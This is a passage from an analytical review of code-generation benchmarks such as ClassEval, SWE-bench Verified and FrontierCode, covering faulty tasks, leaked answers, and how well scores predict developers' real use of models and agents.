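- Specification faults include wrong types, missing conditions and examples that call methods the skeleton doesn't contain. Some descriptions ask for a dictionary without naming the keys it must have.
- Test faults include duplicated tests and tests of the wrong method. In one class, the test for the area of a sphere calls the method for the area of a circle.
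- Reliability faults occur when a test depends on files, random numbers or the current time. A correct class can then fail on one day and pass on another, and a failed test can leave files behind that disturb the next one.

Some of these faults could raise scores rather than lower them, because a model could get the sphere method wrong and still pass the test meant to check it.

To build ClassEval-TDD, the researchers matched the skeletons to the solutions, filled in the missing conditions and gave every description the same format. They changed the file tests to use temporary files, set fixed random seeds and times, and added missing class-level tests. The repaired tests run every line of the solutions. The table shows the percentage of classes that each of eight models got right with each of ClassEval's three generation strategies, before and after the repairs.

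| Model | Holistic | Incremental | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 → 47 | 23 → 46 | 29 → 31 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 36 → 45 | 19 → 29 | 14 → 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32 → 33 | 15 → 16 | 20 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37 → 43 | 28 → 33 | 22 → 31 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44 → 44 | 37 → 50 | 27 → 33 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 47 → 55 | 41 → 53 | 31 → 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42 → 49 | 40 → 48 | 30 → 42 |
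| gemini3-flash | 25 → 57 | 27 → 59 | 22 → 46 |
| Average gain | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Average gain without gemini3-flash | 5 | 10 | 8 |

The averages of 8, 13 and 10 points depend heavily on gemini3-flash, which gained 32 points with holistic generation while the other seven models gained about 5. Its original result looks like a technical failure. Only 34% of its methods passed even one test on ClassEval, compared with 82% to 93% for the other models, including a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. Most of its classes probably broke because of a problem such as a missing import or an answer in the wrong format. The other seven models give a better estimate of how much ordinary faults lower scores.

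The repairs may have made the tasks easier as well as fairer. The researchers completed the descriptions from what the solutions and tests did, so the new descriptions contain information that a developer might not have written down. They also rewrote tests that called several methods to call only one each, so a bug in one method no longer makes another method's test fail.

Even so, no model got more than 59% of the repaired classes right, and the best score on individual methods was 82%. Faulty tasks therefore explain only part of the gap between ClassEval and HumanEval scores.

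### How the repairs changed the ranking of strategies

On the original benchmark, holistic generation was the best strategy for seven of the eight models, and it beat incremental generation by an average of about 10 points across all eight. The repairs halved that lead. Incremental generation became the best strategy for Qwen3-Coder-30B and gemini3-flash, and it came within two points of holistic generation for three other models. The largest change was for DeepSeek-V3, where incremental generation went from the worst strategy to within one class of the best.

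The researchers suggest that the faults hurt incremental generation more because each generated method goes into the prompt for the next one. If a skeleton gives the wrong signature for one method, the model may write several later methods to fit it. This could explain DeepSeek-V3's 23-point gain, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained only one point with the same strategy. Comparisons of strategies on the original ClassEval, including those from 2023, may partly reflect how well each strategy works with faulty instructions.

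### Test-driven generation and dependent methods

The repaired benchmark also has a second set of tests, usually four per method, which a model may see while it writes the class. In the paper's test-driven approach, the model plans an order for the methods, writes each one with its tests in the prompt, and gets up to three attempts to repair it. Separate hidden tests determine the score. The test-driven approach raised the share of correct classes by 12 to 26 percentage points over each model's best ordinary strategy, to a maximum of 71%.

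The largest gain, gpt-oss-120B's rise from 45% to 71%, probably came mostly from seeing the tests, which show exactly what each method should return. Fixing failed code explains little of it, because only 15 of the model's 412 methods failed their visible tests at first. Writing one method at a time can't explain it either, since the model scored just 29% with ordinary incremental generation. If seeing the tests was the main cause, the descriptions still left a good deal unspecified even after the researchers had repaired them. The visible tests may also resemble the hidden ones closely enough to reveal what they check.

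Classes whose methods call one another remained harder under these favourable conditions. Of the 100 classes, 55 contain at least one such call. The models' success rates were 7.5 to 16.4 percentage points lower on these than on the other 45, and about 11 points lower on average. For a single model, a difference of that size could be chance. All eight models showed it, but they attempted the same classes, so a few difficult ones could have lowered every model's score. The comparison also counts only calls between methods, so a class whose methods share fields without calling one another belongs to the easier group.

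### Leaked answers

HumanEval's problems were new when OpenAI wrote them, but programmers have since copied them into many public repositories. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell and colleagues (2024) searched two large collections of training data for HumanEval's solutions, comparing both text and meaning. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) reports that they found matches for 12.2% of HumanEval's problems in The Pile, a general collection, and for 18.9% in The Stack, a collection of GitHub code.

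*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure. The researchers compared 83 benchmarks with StarCoder's training data, which comes from The Stack, and had people check every suspected match. They confirmed leaks for only three HumanEval problems, or 1.8%.

The two methods probably detect different things. Zhou and colleagues' program compares each benchmark problem with a whole training file and flags the pair if they share most of their text. A ten-line function in a file of several hundred lines would not meet that threshold. A search for solutions can find such a function, but it can also find code that somebody wrote independently, since many programmers have added 1 to every element of a list without seeing `incr_list`. The true figure for these collections is therefore probably between the two estimates, and it may be higher for newer training data.

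Even the higher figure would not account for much of the gap. A model that solves 70% of the problems it hasn't seen and all of the 18.9% that leaked would score about 76% overall, six points higher than without the leaks. Leaks could still change which model comes first. Riddell and colleagues found that rankings stayed the same when the leaked problems were removed, but *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* found that they differed between contaminated and clean problems.

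Zhou and colleagues found that StarCoder-7B's pass@1 on APPS, a large collection of programming puzzles, was 4.9 times higher on leaked puzzles than on the others. The model may have memorized the leaked puzzles, but the puzzles that people copy most may also be easier or more familiar in type. The study's leak rate for APPS, 10.8%, seems to be wrong, because 108 leaked puzzles out of 10,000 is about 1.1%.

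The 83 benchmarks included ClassEval, which had no leaks, but not CoderEval or CrossCodeEval. EvoCodeBench, which takes its functions from real repositories, had a leak rate of 6.5%. This difference would be expected if newly written code is less likely to leak than existing code. ClassEval's result shows that Du and colleagues didn't unknowingly rewrite public classes. But StarCoder's data contains GitHub code only up to 2022, and ClassEval appeared in 2023, so the result can't show whether later models trained on ClassEval itself.

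### Defences against leaks

Writing problems by hand, as the HumanEval and ClassEval teams did, protects a benchmark from leaked answers until it is published. After that, anyone can copy the answers into a public repository. Each ClassEval task also took about five person-hours to write, so replacing the tasks regularly would be difficult.

CoderEval's rewritten docstrings offer less protection against leaked answers, because only the description is new. The original function is still on GitHub, usually in a popular project, and its name and signature are in the prompt. A model that has memorized the function may not need the description. RepoClassBench went further by renaming most of the identifiers in its older projects, which removes some of those cues but leaves the logic unchanged.

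CrossCodeEval and RealClassEval instead use recent repositories. Selecting repositories by date is easy to automate, but it works only for models whose training data ends before the chosen date. Rahman and colleagues list training-data cutoffs for six of their seven models, ranging from June 2024 to October 2024 (GPT-5). The training data for all six could therefore include CrossCodeEval's 2023 projects and the benchmark itself.

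CrossCodeEval's scores don't suggest that remembering answers has helped models much. The best Python scores have barely changed since 2024, and they would probably have risen if newer models remembered more of the answers. But all these models may remember about the same share.

RealClassEval's newer half will also stop testing models on unseen code once developers include its projects in training data. Rahman and colleagues recommend replacing these classes periodically, but scores from different years would then come from different tasks, and an improvement could mean either a better model or an easier set of classes.

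A recent repository can also contain old code. Rahman and colleagues excluded forks (copies of whole projects), but they note that models may still have seen near-duplicates. For closed models, a stated cutoff doesn't rule out later training or learning from another model's output. A date rule also doesn't prevent the problem that HumanEvo measured, in which the prompt includes later code from the same repository.

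### Seen and unseen classes

The older half of RealClassEval comes from CodeSearchNet, a collection that many model developers have used for training, so models that relied heavily on memorized code should have done better on it than on the newer half.

Only one of the seven models, GPT-OSS, had a statistically significant difference between older and newer classes, and it was very small and appears to have favoured the newer ones. Across all seven models, the margins of error for this difference ranged from about 9 points lower to 5 points higher.

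This null result is more informative than many, because memory would have been unusually useful with such incomplete prompts. A model that remembered the original code could have filled in hidden names such as `get_domain()` instead of guessing them. An average advantage much larger than 5 points for the older classes would probably have been visible.

But the comparison can't prove that memory had no effect. Rahman and colleagues don't know that all seven models trained on CodeSearchNet. CodeSearchNet is also a collection of separate functions, so a model trained on it would have seen the methods of a class individually, not the whole class. They describe their result as suggestive for this reason.

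The newer classes also have more methods and are much longer, averaging 188 lines compared with 74 for the older ones. Rahman and colleagues report that these differences are not statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with samples of 200 classes each and the spread they give. Longer classes are presumably harder, which should have favored the older half and makes its lack of an advantage more striking. But the older classes may depend on outdated packages or conventions, which could have cancelled out some benefit from memory.

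RealClassEval accepted projects with as few as ten GitHub stars. Code from such a project may appear only once or twice in a model's training data, whereas code from a famous project is repeated in copies, tutorials and discussions online. CoderEval uses some of the most popular projects on GitHub, so RealClassEval's result may not apply to CoderEval.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in 12 famous open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code and has to fix the problem, and the project's own tests check the fix. In CoderEval, DevEval and REPOCOD, the model writes a new function instead, but these benchmarks also rely on tests from real projects.

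OpenAI had already tried to remove faulty tasks before releasing SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three experts on each, and kept 500. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which it considers imperfect but less affected by leaks.

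OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any problem they found. They judged that 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that were difficult for a strong model. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If nobody could fairly solve them, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

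The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentions, so a model could fix the problem under another name and fail every test. RealClassEval's hidden field names cause the same kind of failure. In another 18.8%, the tests check things that the description leaves out. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems, but the task describes only one of them while the tests cover all three.

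OpenAI also checked for leaked answers by using GPT-5 to prompt three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including its line numbers, from little more than the task's identifier. Rewriting the task description, as CoderEval's engineers did, would not have prevented this.

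Zhou and colleagues had found signs of the same weakness in an older training set, StarCoder's, which contained matches for 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks models' results.

When tests require details that the task description doesn't state, a model that remembers the project can pass while an equally skilled one that doesn't will fail. One Django task requires a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1, which was correct. OpenAI counted 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though they seemed almost impossible from the description.

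Other benchmarks that draw on well-known projects face the same risk. REPOCOD, for example, takes functions and tests from Astropy, and Claude Opus 4.5 could quote a comment from Astropy's code word for word.

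## Benchmark scores compared with developers' use and agents' work

A benchmark with sound tests and no leaked answers could still poorly predict which model will help a developer. Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts an outcome outside the test. To measure it for a code benchmark, researchers need several models' scores and a record of how developers fared with the same models.

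A benchmark can predict how models rank, how often each will succeed in practice, or both. If one model scores 95% and another 70%, and developers get more done with the first, the benchmark has ranked them correctly. The scores are accurate success rates only if the first model also correctly writes about 95% of the functions developers ask for. HumanEval scores are clearly too high to predict success rates on project code. Its rankings are harder to judge, because HumanEval and ClassEval had the same two models at the top in 2023 but ordered the weaker ones differently.

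No published study seems to have compared scores on CoderEval, ClassEval or CrossCodeEval with outcomes in practice. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether these benchmarks predict usefulness better than HumanEval, only indirect evidence from studies of other benchmarks.

### Programmers with different assistants

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled study of 243 programmers, about 80% of them computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as possible in a web-based editor. A control group of 39 worked without AI, and the others had either autocomplete or a chat window, powered by one of seven models ranging from CodeLlama-7B to GPT-4o. The 17 tasks included HumanEval problems, data manipulation and changes to existing code, each confined to a single file. The model received the task description only if the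 programmer typed it in, because real assistants also have no direct access to what their users intend.

Without AI, people took an average of 400 seconds per task. They were 78 seconds faster with GPT-3.5, 64 seconds faster with CodeLlama-34B and 60 seconds faster with GPT-4o, but 10 seconds slower with CodeLlama-7B. Only the difference with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no model significantly changed how many tasks people finished. Still, CodeLlama-7B had the lowest HumanEval score and was also the least useful, so HumanEval scores matched at least the coarse ranking of the models by usefulness.

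The gains in score and speed matched less well in size. CodeLlama-34B's chat version scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7B's, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that higher benchmark scores may stop bringing practical benefits after a certain point. That may be true, but the groups had only 25 to 35 people each. The 95% interval for the first speed gain runs from 2.8% to 38.7%, and for the second from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster, so the two speed gains could be the same size.

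With AI help, people spent 26.3% less time on data manipulation and 17.1% less on changes to existing code, but 11.4% more on the algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval. These differences suggest, but don't establish, that the models help least with the kind of problem in HumanEval.

Many participants complained that the model lacked context about what they were doing, and these complaints were not significantly less common with GPT-3.5 than with the weaker models. HumanEval can't reveal this problem because its prompts always include the full task description.

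### Votes in the editor

In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed developers doing their own work. Their Visual Studio Code extension showed two completions from different models, and the developer accepted one or kept typing. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

Chi and colleagues then compared the resulting ranking with those from LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The three correlations were between −0.15 and 0.10. The correlation was 0.62 with votes on coding questions in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers.

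These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only about ten models. A measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.6 to 0.7, and a measured 0.62 is compatible with one from about zero to 0.9. All ten models were also among the best available, and models of similar ability are hard to rank. Mozannar and colleagues chose models with large gaps in benchmark scores, which may be why they found a clearer relationship. Benchmarks probably distinguish weak models from strong ones better than they rank the strongest models.

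Chi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the tasks. Only 18% of their data involved algorithm design, and the median context was about 1,600 characters, four times as long as in HumanEval. They split the votes in several ways to see what mattered most. Of the 90 head-to-head win rates, 28 changed substantially between web or server code and algorithm problems, and 16 between long and short contexts. A benchmark with more context but the wrong mix of tasks could therefore still rank models badly. However, a long context doesn't make code context-dependent, because a long file may contain nothing that the next line needs.

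Codestral-22B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B both score about 49% on CrossCodeEval's Python statements, but they were not equally popular with developers in Copilot Arena. Codestral came close behind the two leaders there, while Qwen did notably worse than the other models built for code. This informal comparison proves little, since it covers only two models and the versions may differ.

The model whose suggestions programmers accept most often may not be the most useful one. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, programmers worked faster with CodeLlama-34B than with CodeLlama-7B, but they accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's.

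*EDIT-Bench* (2025) builds a fixed benchmark from requests that developers made in their editors. It has 540 problems from nearly 500 developers, according to *SAFEdit* (2026), and in each the model must change existing Python or JavaScript code. Its scores correlated at 0.24 with Polyglot, a set of coding exercises, 0.32 with SWE-bench and 0.11 with Chatbot Arena. Each comparison used 17 or 30 shared models. The reported p-value of 0.01 for the correlation of 0.11 can't be right, since even with 30 models it would be about 0.56. The weak correlations show that the benchmarks rank models differently, but not which ranking developers would agree with.

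### A repository benchmark and acceptance rates

The closest evidence on context-dependent benchmarks comes from *RepoMasterEval* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by researchers at ByteDance. Its 288 tasks come from Python and TypeScript repositories. For each task, the researchers removed a piece of code from a file and gave the model the code before and after the gap, along with passages that BM25 found in other files. They then checked the model's answer with the project's tests. To find weak tests, they put small deliberate faults into the original code, and they wrote new tests where the existing ones missed too many of these faults.

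During a one-month deployment, models with higher scores on this benchmark had higher acceptance rates among users. This suggests that scores on a test with repository context can partly predict real use. But ByteDance both built the benchmark and ran the deployment, and acceptance is an imperfect measure of usefulness. The result also doesn't show that repository context made the benchmark more predictive than HumanEval would have been.

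*ContextModule* (2024) reports that, in industrial use, adding code from across the repository made completions more accurate and users more likely to accept them. Context evidently matters to developers, so it is worth testing, but they may not prefer the model with the highest CoderEval or CrossCodeEval score.

In *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?*, which introduced REPOCOD, Liang, Jiang and colleagues argue that scores on CoderEval, DevEval and similar benchmarks can't show how well models would do on real-world coding. REPOCOD's harder tasks from larger projects are more realistic, but realism alone doesn't show that scores predict real-world performance. Showing that would require comparing scores with real-world outcomes, for REPOCOD as much as for the other benchmarks.

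### DevBench and developer telemetry

Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) used Microsoft's usage records for more than a billion code completions to decide what *DevBench* should test. The records included whether developers accepted, rejected or edited the completions. The team sampled 50,000, weighted towards those that developers had rejected or heavily edited. Three researchers labelled 3,000 of these by task type and what had gone wrong, and the team grouped the labels into six categories.

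To protect users' privacy, DevBench's 1,800 tasks contain none of their code. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 wrote new tasks for each category, and people reviewed them. Each of the six programming languages has 300 tasks, 50 per category, so DevBench reflects the kinds of problems developers had but not how often they had them. Because the sample favoured failures, a score of 43% doesn't mean that a model fails on 57% of ordinary requests.

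DevBench scores answers by running hidden tests, by comparing text and by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate their relevance and helpfulness out of ten. The table shows pass@1 and the judge's ratings for five of the nine models. "Low context" tasks have only 10 to 20 lines of code. "Code purpose" tasks require the model to work out rules from the surrounding code. In one, the model must write a method that resumes a paused subscription, and the method must check a waiting period and use an existing helper to record the change.

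| Model | All tasks | Low context | Code purpose | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 54.2% | 37.6% | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 46.7% | 40.1% | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 41.7% | 49.9% | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 34.8% | 45.5% | 9.22 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first among the nine models on low-context tasks but fifth on code purpose. A ranking based on short, nearly self-contained tasks would therefore have been misleading for tasks that depend more on the surrounding code.

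Some of the differences may have technical causes, however. Claude Opus 4.7 passed only 9.9% of the C# tasks, and its C# answers had almost no text in common with the reference solutions. Kumarappan and colleagues see this as a real weakness in the model's C# ability, but answers in the wrong format could produce the same results. The study's limit of 800 tokens per answer may also have cut off answers from models that reason at length first.

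The judge preferred Llama and Mistral, whose answers failed the tests more often than those of the three leaders. Kumarappan and colleagues checked the judge against human ratings of 450 completions and found a correlation of 0.81, so people seem to find the same answers plausible. Developers in Copilot Arena took a median of seven seconds to vote, which leaves little time to notice a subtle error, so they too may have voted partly on plausibility.

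Although DevBench started from real use, Kumarappan and colleagues don't compare models' scores with how often developers accept their suggestions. They also kept only problems that a model could solve from the code before and after the cursor. This makes the tasks fair but excludes the dependence on other files that CrossCodeEval tests.

### The objection from coding agents

Developers now hand many tasks to coding agents, and single-prompt benchmarks are an incomplete guide to how well agents do them. Many of the failures on CoderEval and DevEval came from definitions missing from the prompt, which an agent can look up. An agent writing `due_date` can find `LOAN_DAYS` and `next_open_day` in `rules.py`, and can learn from a failed test that 19 June is wrong. Single-prompt tests also omit skills that an agent needs, such as deciding which files to read. A model that uses `next_open_day` correctly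 when it is in the prompt is of little help if it never looks for such a function by itself.

But an agent's success rate combines all these skills. If the agent returns 19 June, it may never have opened `rules.py`, or it may have read the file and ignored it. The software around the model can fail too, as when some of Claude Code's runs on PolyCodeEval crashed or timed out. Putting `rules.py` in a single prompt removes the need to search and tests whether the model can use the code. Researchers can also add or remove one definition at a time, which is much harder when the agent chooses what to read.

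Cognition accepts a similar point in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), even though it sells a coding agent, Devin, and wants tests of more independent work. It praises Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks spell out their requirements in detail, as "a great benchmark for isolating pure model intelligence". Terminal-Bench also tests agents, so Cognition is referring to complete instructions rather than single prompts, but the reasoning is the same.

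This defence works only if the prompt contains what the model needs. It applies better to ClassEval and RepoExec, which supply most of the relevant context, than to CrossCodeEval, where scores also depend on the search for that context. It doesn't apply to Yu and colleagues' original CoderEval experiments, in which the models had to guess private names that an agent could have looked up.

### Whole repositories from a design

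*RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave models a much larger task without making them search for information. The benchmark has 61 Python repositories created after December 2024. For each one, the model has to write all the code from a description of what the software should do and design diagrams that list the packages, classes, fields and method signatures and show how they depend on one another.

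GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 score above 90% on HumanEval, but the best of six models on RealBench passed an average of 19.39% of tests. Scores were above 40% for repositories with fewer than 500 lines and below 15% for those with more than 2,000. The models were good at creating the classes and packages in the design diagrams, but the code inside often had syntax or logic errors. The design supplied the names, so missing names can't explain most of the failures.

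The drop between small and large repositories could come from greater length, more dependencies or both, because about 71% of the code units in the smallest group are standalone, compared with 26% in the largest. Writing everything at once worked best for repositories below 1,000 lines, while writing one module at a time worked best for larger ones.

RealBench supports both sides of the argument about agents. It shows that models can fail even when given a detailed design, which a test with a search step would have obscured. But an agent would notice many syntax errors as soon as it ran the code, so 19.39% probably understates what the same models could do with ordinary tools. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably do better.

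### Code that a maintainer would merge

FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark, tests whether a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, would merge an agent's finished work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, each task pairs a real repository with one issue, and the agent works on the issue alone in a container.

Maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria for FrontierCode, spending more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A change that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Tests check whether the code works, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. The agent's own tests must also fail on the original code, since a test that passes before the fix can't detect the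 problem.

OpenAI found overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified. To avoid this problem, FrontierCode lets a language model adapt its tests to the names the agent chose. The adapted tests should reject fewer good answers, though the model could also make mistakes.

In one task, the agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output was exactly right, but the change failed a blocking criterion because if someone later redirects warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination. Copying the Sunday rule into `due_date` creates the same kind of problem.

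Opus had just written `LOG_WARNING()` itself, so missing information can't explain this failure. A single-prompt test could measure the same weakness if it scored how the code uses existing functions as well as what it returns. The objection based on agents' work is therefore partly an objection to scoring code only by its behaviour.

FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, requires larger changes and has more blocking criteria. It also puts more weight on unstated requirements, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the issue mentions only one place. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, while the other six models in Cognition's comparison scored between 17.7% and 28.6%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A change with a blocking fault scores zero and an acceptable one can still lose points, so at least 49.1% of Fable's changes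 must have had no blocking fault.

GPT-6 Astra scores above 90% on HumanEval+, which is a very poor predictor of its much lower score on FrontierCode. The gap can't be attributed to context alone, because FrontierCode's tasks are also much larger and its standards stricter. Readers also can't tell from FrontierCode's total score why a change failed.

FrontierCode comes closer to a maintainer's decision than the other benchmarks do, but it relies on criteria that maintainers wrote in advance. Like the others, it doesn't measure whether developers get more done with one model than another. Cognition also keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks, which makes an independent audit difficult. Agent benchmarks need such audits too. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, are broken.
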